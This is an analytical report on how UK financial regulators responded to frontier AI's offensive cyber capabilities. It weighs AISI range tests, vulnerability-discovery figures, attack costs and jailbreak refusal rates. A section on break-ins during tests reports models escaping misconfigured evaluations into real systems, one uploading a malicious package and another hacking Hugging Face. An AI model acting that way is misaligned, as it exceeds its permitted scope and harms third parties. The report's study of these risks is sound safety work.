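The committee was mainly worried about banks and insurers using AI, for example to decide who gets a loan, whereas the joint statement is mainly about criminals using AI against them. The case for rules that don't depend on the technology is stronger for attacks, because a limit on the length of an outage protects customers whether a person or a model caused it. The technology may matter much more when a bank's own AI rejects a loan application, because the customer may want an explanation that the bank can't easily get from the model.

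The regulators' worry about detailed rules also predates frontier AI. The official quoted by Norton Rose Fulbright said that any attempt to "etch standards in stone" was likely to become outmoded. For example, the Cyber Essentials certificate requires organisations to install critical updates within 14 days. According to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026), the regulators said in November that attackers with advanced AI could exploit vulnerabilities within hours or days instead of weeks or months. If the PRA had written the 14-day limit into its rules in 2023, a bank could now comply and still leave its login page open to attack for most of those 14 days.

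This is a good argument against putting numbers about AI into rules, but a much weaker one against specific rules on basic security. CBEST testers found staff still keeping passwords in spreadsheets, and a ban on that would have been as sensible in 2016 as it would be now. Firms that neglect such basics have already failed to respond to years of flexible expectations, and they seem the least likely to respond to another document they are free to ignore.

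The drawback of such rules is that firms might do only what is listed, and a small insurer might spend money on a control that makes little difference to it. A reasonable approach would be to rely on supervision for the few hundred large institutions that supervisors see regularly, and to set a short list of fixed requirements for the thousands of firms they seldom see. The authorities have mostly preferred to give examples. On 14 May, the day before the joint statement, the FCA asked the industry for examples of good and poor uses of AI in financial services, as Cooley's *Busy Week for AI* (2026) reports.

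### What the authorities did next

On 19 November 2026 the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA published draft guidance on managing cyber risk and asked for comments by 26 February 2027. *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026) explains that the regulators meant to clarify how existing rules apply to cyber security and did not propose new ones. They advised boards to take responsibility for cyber risk. Katharine Braddick, by then chief executive of the PRA, said regulators needed confidence that firms had strong controls and could "detect, contain and recover quickly from incidents".

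The guidance is aimed mainly at firms regulated by both the PRA and the FCA, which are banks, building societies and insurers. The regulators said that payment companies, electronic money companies and investment exchanges should read and apply it too. The operational resilience rules cover nearly the same firms. Small investment advisers, whom the May statement also addressed, are again mostly subject only to the general principles.

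If a firm followed final FCA guidance in the circumstances it was written for, the FCA would treat the firm as having complied with the part of the rule that the guidance explains. The joint statement doesn't give firms that assurance. The FCA doesn't treat its guidance as binding, and a firm can comply with a rule in some other way. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said that firms had asked for clarity on what good cyber resilience looks like. He also said, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules."

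The regulators left AI out of the draft. They put the AI material into a separate set of "effective practices", which are neither formal expectations nor open to formal consultation, according to Financial News. One likely reason is speed, since the consultation closes more than nine months after the joint statement and the regulators will then need time to read the replies and finish the text. They can revise a set of practices whenever a new model makes it out of date. The drawback is that the advice most closely connected to the May warning has the least legal weight.

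The regulators also pointed to a rise in attacks. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October 2026 than in any other month of the previous year and a half, and 52% more than in May 2025, the earlier peak. The figure covers only one month, and some of the increase may come from firms reporting more readily. It also doesn't show how many attackers used AI. Similar jumps occurred before frontier AI could have caused them. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Cyber-attacks are on the increase* (2022) mentions a 52% rise in reports of material incidents in 2021.

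Some evidence suggests that firms were paying attention without being forced to. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 64% of respondents said awareness of frontier AI had increased management attention to vulnerability management and patching more than to any other area. The survey can't separate the effect of the joint statement from that of the Mythos headlines, and more management attention doesn't always lead to more patching.

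The Treasury Committee got part of what it wanted on stress tests. The Bank will include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 test of operational resilience, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The test will examine how financial institutions would cope with sophisticated cyber incidents and the resulting disruption. The committee had asked for tests of a different danger, market shocks driven by AI. Breeden said in April that the Bank was studying those shocks through scenario analysis.

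The incident-reporting rules that take effect on 18 March 2027 will be binding. The regulators announced them in March 2026, together with a requirement to keep a register of third-party suppliers. Araullo, in *UK regulators tighten cyber rules as third-party breaches surge*, says the rules will affect almost all regulated firms. Over 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party. The law firm Alston & Bird sees the new requirements as an extension of the operational resilience regime. The register should help the regulators find out which banks use a supplier that has just been broken into.

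Parliament has also been considering the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025. It would update the UK's general cyber security regulations for essential services such as energy, water and transport. Those regulations leave out banks because banks have their own regulators and rules, so the bill would affect them mainly through their suppliers. It would extend the regulations to data centres and to many of the companies that manage other organisations' IT, and would require them to report a serious incident within 24 hours. These suppliers would have legal duties, with large fines for breaking them, in addition to any security terms in their contracts with banks.

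In *What the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill means in practice*, dated 7 August 2026, Perez (2026) urged financial advisers and other firms to start assessing the bill without waiting for it to become law. Perez works for Ekco, which sells managed IT and security services, so he has an interest in firms preparing early. The advice is still sensible for a firm about to sign a five-year contract with an IT supplier.

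## What could AI models do in cyber tests by May 2026?

A supervisor who tells a bank that a severe AI-driven attack is plausible is relying largely on one sentence of the joint statement, in which the authorities compare frontier models with "a skilled practitioner". They claim that the models are more skilled than such a person, work faster and at greater scale, and cost less. On 15 May there was good public evidence for speed on single tasks, scale in finding flaws, and skill on self-contained tasks. The evidence for skill in whole attacks was mixed, and there was very little evidence on cost.

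The authorities most likely drew on tests by AISI for their statement. They don't name their source in the text, though in the FCA's web version the words "cyber capabilities" link to an outside page. On the day the statement appeared, MLex's *UK financial services firms warned of frontier AI cyber risks* (2026) connected it with British tests of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The UK government had cited AISI's test of Mythos in an open letter to business leaders in April. In July, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 in the first footnote of a letter to Meg Hillier.

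### Self-contained tasks

The simpler of AISI's two kinds of test is the capture-the-flag task, in which a person or model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. In the bill-payment app described earlier, for example, testers might hide the string in another customer's account. If a model returned the string, that would prove it had found and exploited the missing check, so testers wouldn't have to judge its explanation.

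The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* describes a set of 95 of these tasks at four levels of difficulty, which AISI calls technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. AISI says an expert task typically calls for ten or more years of experience and an apprentice task for less than one. It built the advanced tasks with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. They cover reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), exploits for flaws in how programs handle memory, disguised malware, and attacks on encryption.

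No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI averaged its results over five runs and let the model use up to 50 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write.

AISI then tested GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 71.4% of expert attempts, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. The Decoder notes that this gap is within the margin of error. Mythos Preview's score was a little below its earlier one, but the drop was not much bigger than the gap between the two models. Other recent models were clearly behind, with 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. On practitioner tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 99% of the time.

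That 99% is the result closest to the authorities' wording, though they don't define "skilled practitioner" and may not have had AISI's levels in mind. It doesn't settle the comparison, because AISI's posts on these tests don't include human success rates, and a good practitioner might also solve nearly all of the tasks. The expert results are more informative, because someone with five years' experience would presumably fail many tasks that call for ten years, and the two best models solved about 70% of them.

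### Attacks on whole practice networks

AISI says that capture-the-flag tasks test skills one at a time, while a real attack can require dozens of steps across many machines. So it also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a person or model can safely try a whole attack.

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four zones. The model starts inside the network without any passwords. It has to explore, find weaknesses, steal login details, move from machine to machine and reach a protected database. AISI divides this into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

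In April AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens for each. It finished the whole attack in three, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16.

Ten attempts is a small sample, so Mythos's three successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 11% to 60% (by Wilson's method). The completed runs alone also don't prove that Mythos was better than Opus 4.6, which finished none of its ten. If the two models were equally good and three of their 20 attempts succeeded, all three successes would be Mythos's by chance about one time in ten. Mythos's higher average number of steps and the capture-the-flag results make luck a less likely explanation.

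Mythos's attempts also varied widely around that average. If each completed run counts as 32 steps, the three successes account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps Mythos completed, which leaves an average of about 18 for the other seven attempts, not far above Opus 4.6. So Mythos seems to have been only slightly better than its predecessor on most attempts, but on three it got past whatever had stopped the others and completed every step.

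By mid-May AISI had more results, including some for a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

| Model and month of report | The Last Ones | 95% interval | Cooling Tower |
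|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, April | 2 of 10 | 6% to 51% | Not completed |
| GPT-5.5, May | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% | Not completed |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% | 3 of 10 |

AISI doesn't explain why its figure for GPT-5.5 rose from two to three, but one success in ten is too small a difference to mean much. Even the rise from three to six for Mythos could be partly luck, since the two intervals overlap widely. Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version had improved.

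Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April, both Mythos and GPT-5.5 got stuck in the office-style computer systems that lead to the industrial equipment, so the range also tested skills that an attacker would need against a bank.

The newer checkpoint had the same name as the April version, and Anthropic hadn't launched it as a new product. So a bank that reviewed its defences only when an AI company announced a new model could miss such an improvement.

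Success also depends on how much computing power the tester allows. AISI found that models kept completing more steps as it let them use more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, and it expects a higher limit to bring further gains. An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, and AISI's ranges had no defenders.

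These results support the authorities' sentence less strongly than the capture-the-flag scores do. Finishing a 20-hour attack without help previously took an expert. But in April Mythos Preview succeeded in only three attempts out of ten, and a company would not be satisfied with that rate from a skilled human tester. AISI concluded only that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" business systems once it had access to the network.

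### How quickly the models were improving

The authorities expected the risks to grow, and AISI's main evidence on this is a measure called the time horizon. AISI estimates how long each of its self-contained cyber tasks would take a human expert. It timed people on more than a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. It then runs a model on all the tasks and calculates the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time.

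Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, would succeed four times in five on tasks, similar to AISI's, that take a human expert 16 minutes. The 16 minutes is the expert's time, not how long the model worked.

AISI does this for the best models at each date and fits an exponential curve to the results. If the doubling time, which is how long the curve takes to double, is *d* months, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) in a year. With a doubling time of eight months, a time horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes in a year. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, it would grow to more than 90 minutes.

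News reports and officials have given doubling times ranging from about four months to eight. The estimates differ mainly because they were made at different dates and are based on different kinds of task.

| Doubling time | Kind of task | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | Cyber | AISI's estimate in November 2025 |
| 4.7 months | Cyber | AISI's estimate in February 2026, for progress since late 2024 |
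| 4.2 months | Software engineering | Results since late 2024 from METR, a research non-profit, without Mythos Preview |
| 4 months | Software engineering | The same results with Mythos Preview |

AISI regards the fall between the two cyber estimates, from eight months to 4.7, as a real acceleration. It followed the arrival in late 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. METR's figures are close to the later estimate, but they measure software engineering, which is a broader skill than hacking.

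ThreatCluster's *AI Models Achieve Breakthroughs in Autonomous Cybersecurity Tasks*, a summary on a security news site, gives a doubling time of under 4.2 months for AISI's cyber results, but that number comes from METR's software tasks. It also describes the finding as a reduction in the time models need, when AISI was measuring how long the tasks would take people.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than even the 4.7-month trend predicted. AISI said it couldn't tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. This was partly because its tasks had become too easy. The longest takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and the sixth too once AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI had set this limit low so that it could compare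 models over time. Without it, the models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

The exact figures are uncertain for other reasons too. AISI has timed few people on the six longest tasks, and different experts might have been faster or slower. It also fitted the curve to a small number of models, although when it left out any one of them, the estimate from before Mythos stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The trend up to February therefore looks reliable, but the pace since then is uncertain.

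The time horizons make the authorities' claim about skill more convincing for self-contained tasks. By 15 May the two best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take an expert a full working day. But the authorities' claim was broader, and AISI says that its tasks cover only some of the capabilities that matter in real attacks. For example, a skilled human attacker knows how to avoid setting off alarms, but AISI's ranges did not penalise models for setting them off. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that the best models exceeded a skilled practitioner at finding and exploiting flaws and could sometimes complete a whole attack.

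### Speed

In AISI's test, GPT-5.5 solved a reverse-engineering task in 10 minutes and 22 seconds, while a human expert might take about 12 hours, according to Digital Today.

This is a single task, and AISI may have picked it because the result was so striking. But the margin is wide. Even ten attempts of that length would have taken the model less than two hours. The AISI post on Mythos Preview also describes the model finding and exploiting vulnerabilities on its own in tests that would take human professionals days.

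Models' speed over a whole attack is less certain. AISI limits the runs on its ranges by tokens and doesn't report how many hours they took, so its 20-hour estimate for a human can't be compared with a model's time. A model reads and types far faster than a person, but it can waste a lot of effort on a wrong idea, and seven of Mythos's first ten attempts ended without reaching the database.

The authorities' claim of "significantly higher speed" is therefore well supported for separate tasks within an attack, such as finding a flaw and writing the exploit. These two tasks matter most when a bank is trying to install a patch before someone attacks. The claim is plausible for a complete attack, but AISI's published results don't establish it.

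### Scale

Most of the evidence on how many vulnerabilities AI models can find comes from Anthropic. Mythos Preview took only a few weeks to find the thousands of vulnerabilities that Anthropic announced in April, nearly all without human guidance. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes gave some outside support. Anthropic published its detailed figures on 22 May, a week after the joint statement, so the authorities can't have taken them from the public record. But the figures help to show whether the authorities were right.

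Mythos Preview had found 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and this number drew the most attention. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone checked it. Far fewer had passed each of the later stages.

| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | All candidates | Rated high or critical |
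|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,900 | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | Not given | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 530 |
| Patched | 97 | 75 |

The figures for all candidates come from Anthropic's dashboard, as reported by The Decoder, and those for the more serious ones come from Anthropic's update. The stages don't form a simple sequence, since 1,129 of the 1,596 reports to maintainers went out without an outside check, often at the maintainers' request. Some of those may be false alarms. The ratings for the 530 reported flaws come partly from people and partly from the model.

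People had confirmed only about 7.5% of the 23,019 candidates, but nobody had checked most of the rest. Of the serious-looking candidates that people did check, 90.6% were real. The other 9.4% were false alarms, which is a low rate for an automated tool working through unfamiliar code. Anthropic's six outside security firms did most of this checking, and they had to reproduce each problem before they confirmed it.

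The model was less reliable at judging how serious a flaw was. People checked 1,752 of the 6,202 candidates it had rated high or critical. Of these, 165 were false alarms, 493 were real but not confirmed as that serious, and 1,094 (62.4%) were confirmed as high or critical. Anthropic applies this percentage to all 6,202 and predicts that nearly 3,900 will prove to be serious. The calculation works only if the checked candidates are typical of the rest.

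Anthropic's "confirmed as real" category also includes flaws that someone had already reported and flaws that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the faulty code. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable but slower measure of impact.

The 97 patches are few next to the 23,019 candidates. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to an open-source security mailing list, relayed the patch count and the fact that the 1,596 reports covered 281 projects. The low count mostly reflects how long people take to check and repair software. Maintainers normally have 90 days before the details of a flaw become public, and many of the reports were only weeks old. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. By 2 November, Anthropic's dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) showed 37,966 candidates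 from all its Claude models, 6,009 confirmed flaws and 629 patches.

One of the patched flaws was in wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let a criminal forge the certificates that devices use to check a website's identity. A bank customer could have visited a fake copy of the bank's website and seen nothing wrong.

Anthropic had an interest in reporting large numbers, but its partners reported similar experiences. Anthropic said the partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in about a month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times faster than before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, and considered the rate of false alarms better than that of human testers. Nobody has published a breakdown of the partners'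 total like the one for open-source projects, so the 10,000 figure deserves less weight than the 1,094 for those projects.

No individual practitioner could find and document over a thousand serious flaws in a few months, so "greater scale" is right about discovery, but attackers may not be able to use the flaws at the same scale. Anthropic's model searched public code, and an attacker usually can't read the code a bank has written for itself. An attacker would also have to turn each flaw into an exploit and find a bank that runs the faulty software. AISI's ranges show that a model can combine such steps in one small network, but AISI didn't test attacks on hundreds of networks at once.

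### Cost

The few available prices for single tasks are very low. A machine-written summary on automated-website.pages.dev puts the cost of GPT-5.5's ten-minute reverse-engineering task at $1.73. The page wrongly calls GPT-5.5 the first model to complete The Last Ones, so the price is only a rough guide. But even 50 times that amount would be well below an expert's pay for 12 hours.

In another project, AISI found that a frontier model could work out a five-step attack through a badly configured system for under £150 in tokens. The attack would have let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. The whole project used less than £1,000 of tokens, not counting the engineers' time. The project may have come after the joint statement, in which case the authorities could not have relied on it.

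For whole attacks, it was unclear whether AI models or human experts had the advantage. An April blog post that appeared on bubbles.town argued that, at the prices and success rates of the time, a human expert would have completed The Last Ones more cheaply, quickly and reliably than Mythos Preview.

A rough calculation shows why that is possible. At three successes in ten, an attacker needs 3.3 attempts on average for each completed attack, or about 333 million tokens if every attempt uses its full allowance of 100 million. If a human expert charges £100 an hour and succeeds in 20 hours, the attack costs £2,000, so the model is cheaper only if a million tokens cost less than about £6. At six successes in ten, the rate of the newer Mythos, the limit rises to about £12. Successful runs may stop before they use all their tokens, which would lower the model's cost, and a human expert might fail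 too. Still, the comparison depends heavily on the price of tokens and the success rate, both of which can change within months.

In May the Bank and the other authorities wrote of "lower cost" without qualification. In his July letter Bailey wrote that frontier models "can be costly to use at scale", which might limit what criminals with little money could do with them. Both can be true, since a criminal might spend a few pounds on a single flaw and many thousands on long attacks against a hundred banks. But "lower cost" is the least well supported part of the authorities' sentence, because on 15 May it was a reasonable judgement about single tasks, while no published figures established it for a complete attack on a network.

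## Do the test results carry over to real, defended networks?

In its spring tests, AISI used networks with no active defenders or defensive tools, and it did not penalise models for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI pointed out these limits in April, and because of them it couldn't say for sure whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. A sceptic could accept all of AISI's scores and still doubt that frontier AI had made a well-run bank much easier to attack.

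Defenders matter because attacks produce activity that can be detected. Suppose a criminal has taken over a branch employee's laptop and tries stolen passwords on one server after another. In a bank, the failed logins should raise an alarm, and an analyst can then cut the laptop off from the network. On AISI's spring ranges, a model could fail a hundred times and try again without being cut off.

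Even fairly inattentive defenders could make a big difference to a long attack such as The Last Ones, which has 32 steps. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing each step and stopped the attack as soon as they did, only about 19% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded would reach the end (0.95^32). With a 1% chance per step, 72% would. This calculation is rough, because real steps differ in how easy they are to detect, and defenders may not read an alert until hours after it is raised.

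Bailey (2026) made the same objection in his letter to Meg Hillier of 9 July, writing that success in simulations didn't by itself show that models could reliably attack well-defended targets in the real world. He added that other evidence suggested even the most advanced models still struggled to operate "reliably, persistently and covertly" in more demanding conditions. He also wrote that they could be costly to use at scale and that only trusted partners had access to the most powerful versions.

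Eight weeks earlier, the Bank, the Treasury and the FCA had told firms, without these qualifications, that the models' abilities exceeded a skilled practitioner's. Both the warning and the qualifications can be true, because most skilled practitioners would also fail to break into a well-defended bank. Bailey didn't expect the limits to last. He wrote that models had already overcome constraints that experts had thought important, and that AI was starting to speed up AI research. He also expected similar capabilities to spread to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter.

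The objection is much weaker for a badly defended firm. The CBEST testers found weak passwords and poorly separated networks even at important financial institutions, and a firm with those problems is more like The Last Ones than a well-defended firm is.

It also applies mainly to the later stages of an attack, since models had already found flaws in real software, such as the Firefox browser. The five-step attack that AISI found was in a real system too, a badly configured test copy of its own research platform. But AISI's engineers were working with the models and wanted them to succeed, whereas someone attacking a bank would have to get past its security team.

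### A harder range

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with better defences. On 1 December it published results from the hardest one so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy simulates the computer network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that the NCSC reviewed the design. The work took five months. The abstract of AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), calls the network "threat-modelled", meaning that the designers worked out how an attacker might get in and planned the defences accordingly.

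AISI had deliberately left a weak route through its earlier ranges, so the models were working on problems that could be solved. It left no such route in Zero Energy, so a model could succeed only by finding one the designers hadn't intended.

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
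| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated fault in AISI's equipment. Twelve successes out of 12 are compatible with a true success rate of about 76% to 100%, by Wilson's method. In May the best model had succeeded in six out of ten attempts at The Last Ones, which was easier. Two models solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it, although AISI had expected it to stay difficult for some time.

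The "five hours" in Constantin's headline refers to GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took nearly three times as long. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects to some reports' comparison of the five hours with the five months it took to build the range, because attacking a network is a different task from building one.

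A better reason to think the models showed great skill is that they found routes left open by the specialists who had designed and reviewed the network. According to Thesis9, AISI says both Astra models did "original and experimental security research". They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen models do on its ranges before. These results still don't directly compare the models with human attackers, because defenders have to close every route and an attacker needs only one.

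The test had important limits, and AISI was open about them.

- **Safeguards were off.** OpenAI's public models refuse many requests for help with hacking. AISI disabled those protections to find out what the models could do without them.
- **Nobody was watching.** Zero Energy had automated security controls, but no team was there to notice an attack and respond to it.
- **The models had a head start.** A set-up error gave them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login details, but they were in roughly the position of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. AISI plans to test the outside and inside starting points separately in the next version.
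- **The network was small.** It had no cloud systems and no real users. A large bank is more complicated to get around, but it also has thousands of employees an attacker could try to trick.

The head start matters to a bank that wants to know whether a model could get in from the internet. It matters less for a comparison with the spring, because models also began The Last Ones inside the network without passwords. The models had no internet access, though, so they couldn't look anything up or download new tools as a real attacker could. Thesis9 reports that AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" on what the models can do. That is reasonable for their skill at breaking into networks, but adding defenders could still lower their success rate.

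### What remained of Bailey's limits

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, four months after Bailey's letter. The results remove some, but not all, of the limits he described.

Reliability improved most. The two Astra models together succeeded in all 23 completed runs, so reliability no longer seems to be a serious obstacle on a small, unguarded network where the attacker has a foothold. It may still be an obstacle on better-protected targets. The security company Irregular, which had helped AISI build some of its harder tasks, also tested GPT-6 Astra. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that the model could consistently find and exploit serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but didn't succeed against "fully hardened" ones.

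That doesn't necessarily conflict with AISI's result on Zero Energy, which was also a hardened network, because networks are hardened to different degrees. Hardening is also part of how OpenAI defines "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk. A model reaches that level if it can either develop exploits for previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal. AISI considers that its results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models, mainly on the second ground. A bank can't tell from the rating whether its own network is hardened enough to keep the models out.

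**Cost** is no longer much of a limit for a single attack of this kind. In April it was still unclear whether a model or a human expert would be cheaper for a whole attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, or about £128 at the late-November exchange rate. An expert charging £100 an hour would have to take over Zero Energy in about 77 minutes to match that. A hundred attacks at the median cost would come to less than $17,000, which many criminal groups could afford. A larger and better-guarded network would probably take more attempts and computing, so the cost of attacking a major bank is still unknown.

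This strengthens the authorities' claim of "lower cost", which had little evidence behind it in May, though the new figures cover only one network.

In cyber security, **persistence** usually means keeping access to a network after the first break-in, even when the victim restarts machines and changes passwords. A model that works through a problem for 42 hours is persistent in the ordinary sense, but not necessarily in this one. Zero Energy had no security team to remove the models, so the test doesn't show whether they could have kept their access.

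**Stealth** is the biggest remaining limit. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, separate sets of short tasks in several skills. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evading detection was 52%, barely changed from 51%.

The NCSC said the AI tools that criminals used in the autumn were also easy to detect. But TechTarget's *AI attacks lack stealth* (2026) had already reported in August that Chinese hackers were using AI in slow, careful attacks to avoid detection. A skilled attacker can partly make up for a model's lack of stealth by telling it to wait between steps or stay away from certain machines.

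Noise also helps defenders only if someone responds in time. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would finish at about half past nine on Saturday morning. A bank whose analysts work through the night would have many hours to stop it, but a small investment adviser whose IT contractor reads the alerts on Monday would learn of it only after it had finished.

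When Bailey wrote, the main barrier was that most people had no **access** to the most capable models. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with safeguards, and limits a more permissive version to approved security users. For the public version, the barrier now depends mostly on how well the safeguards work.

OpenAI tested its safeguards with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its restrictions. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an 8.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. A complete attack takes much more than one disallowed answer, though, and OpenAI applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The safeguards probably stop most casual criminals and slow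 down more determined ones.

The NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) on the same day as AISI's results, without waiting for a test with live defenders. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) quotes the post as calling the results "a significant step up in cyber capability", and says the NCSC advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet. This is good advice even though the models began inside Zero Energy, because exposing fewer systems gives an attacker fewer chances to get the foothold that AISI's mistake gave the models.

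### Break-ins during tests

*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real companies' systems over the summer of 2026, during evaluations meant to test their hacking skills safely. In most cases the models got in by basic means, such as reusing login details left exposed.

Anthropic disclosed four such incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In its September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, it said the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

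These were accidents, and they differ from criminal attacks in ways that matter to a bank. The developers didn't choose the victims or try to make money from them, whereas a criminal would pick a target worth robbing and have to steal something and get away with it. The incidents are also weak evidence about stealth, because a model that has been told it is in a simulation has little reason to hide. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases.

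But the accidents prove that models can get into some real companies' systems, and they suggest that test ranges can be harder than real networks. Investment International reports that while OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The same model failed every attempt at the Zero Energy range. So a model's failure on a difficult range is poor evidence that real companies are safe from it.

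The Hugging Face incident led to a public argument about British banks. Connor Axitoes, a policy analyst at the British Conservation Alliance, wrote in the Daily Mail that the Bank of England's cyber security was less sophisticated than Hugging Face's. He claimed a rogue or malicious model could "easily" get into every high-street bank. Bailey replied in an open letter that the claim about the Bank's defences was "totally wrong, unfounded and dangerous", but agreed that the public should be concerned about the wider risk to the financial sector.

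Axitoes's argument goes much too far, because a break-in at one technology company shows little about British banks, whose defences may be quite different. Bailey offered mostly assurance, since he couldn't describe the Bank's defences without helping attackers. His best evidence was that the regulators require banks to prove themselves in stress tests and in penetration tests such as CBEST. Those tests have repeatedly found weaknesses, so they are stronger evidence for his claim that someone checks the banks' defences than for any claim that the defences are good.

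### Attacks by criminals and governments

For several months after the joint statement, people found far more flaws than attackers seemed to use. In June the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyber operations within months. Martin wrote that by 22 September software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, but no similar rise in attacks had appeared.

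On 3 November Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. He said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Three weeks later the NCSC did report a change. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) described attackers' use of "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that let an AI model run hacking tools and decide what to do next. Their makers originally intended them for security testers. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC as saying it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, affecting organisations in several sectors.

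Artex was the best known of these frameworks. The FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it, and attackers had reportedly used it in October to compromise the European Commission. Martin names no other victim and doesn't say whether any British financial firms were affected.

The NCSC's two November warnings are more compatible than they seem, because AI-assisted attacks can rise without attackers using the thousands of flaws that models had just discovered. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses it saw attackers exploit were new. They included forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an AI tool can find in minutes. It said that good basic security could prevent nearly all of what it had seen.

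The attackers didn't need the best models either. The NCSC said they were using "cheap, capable open models" or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. A typical attacker could already get the hacking tools inside the frameworks, but these attackers gained speed, low cost and the ability to search a whole network without getting tired.

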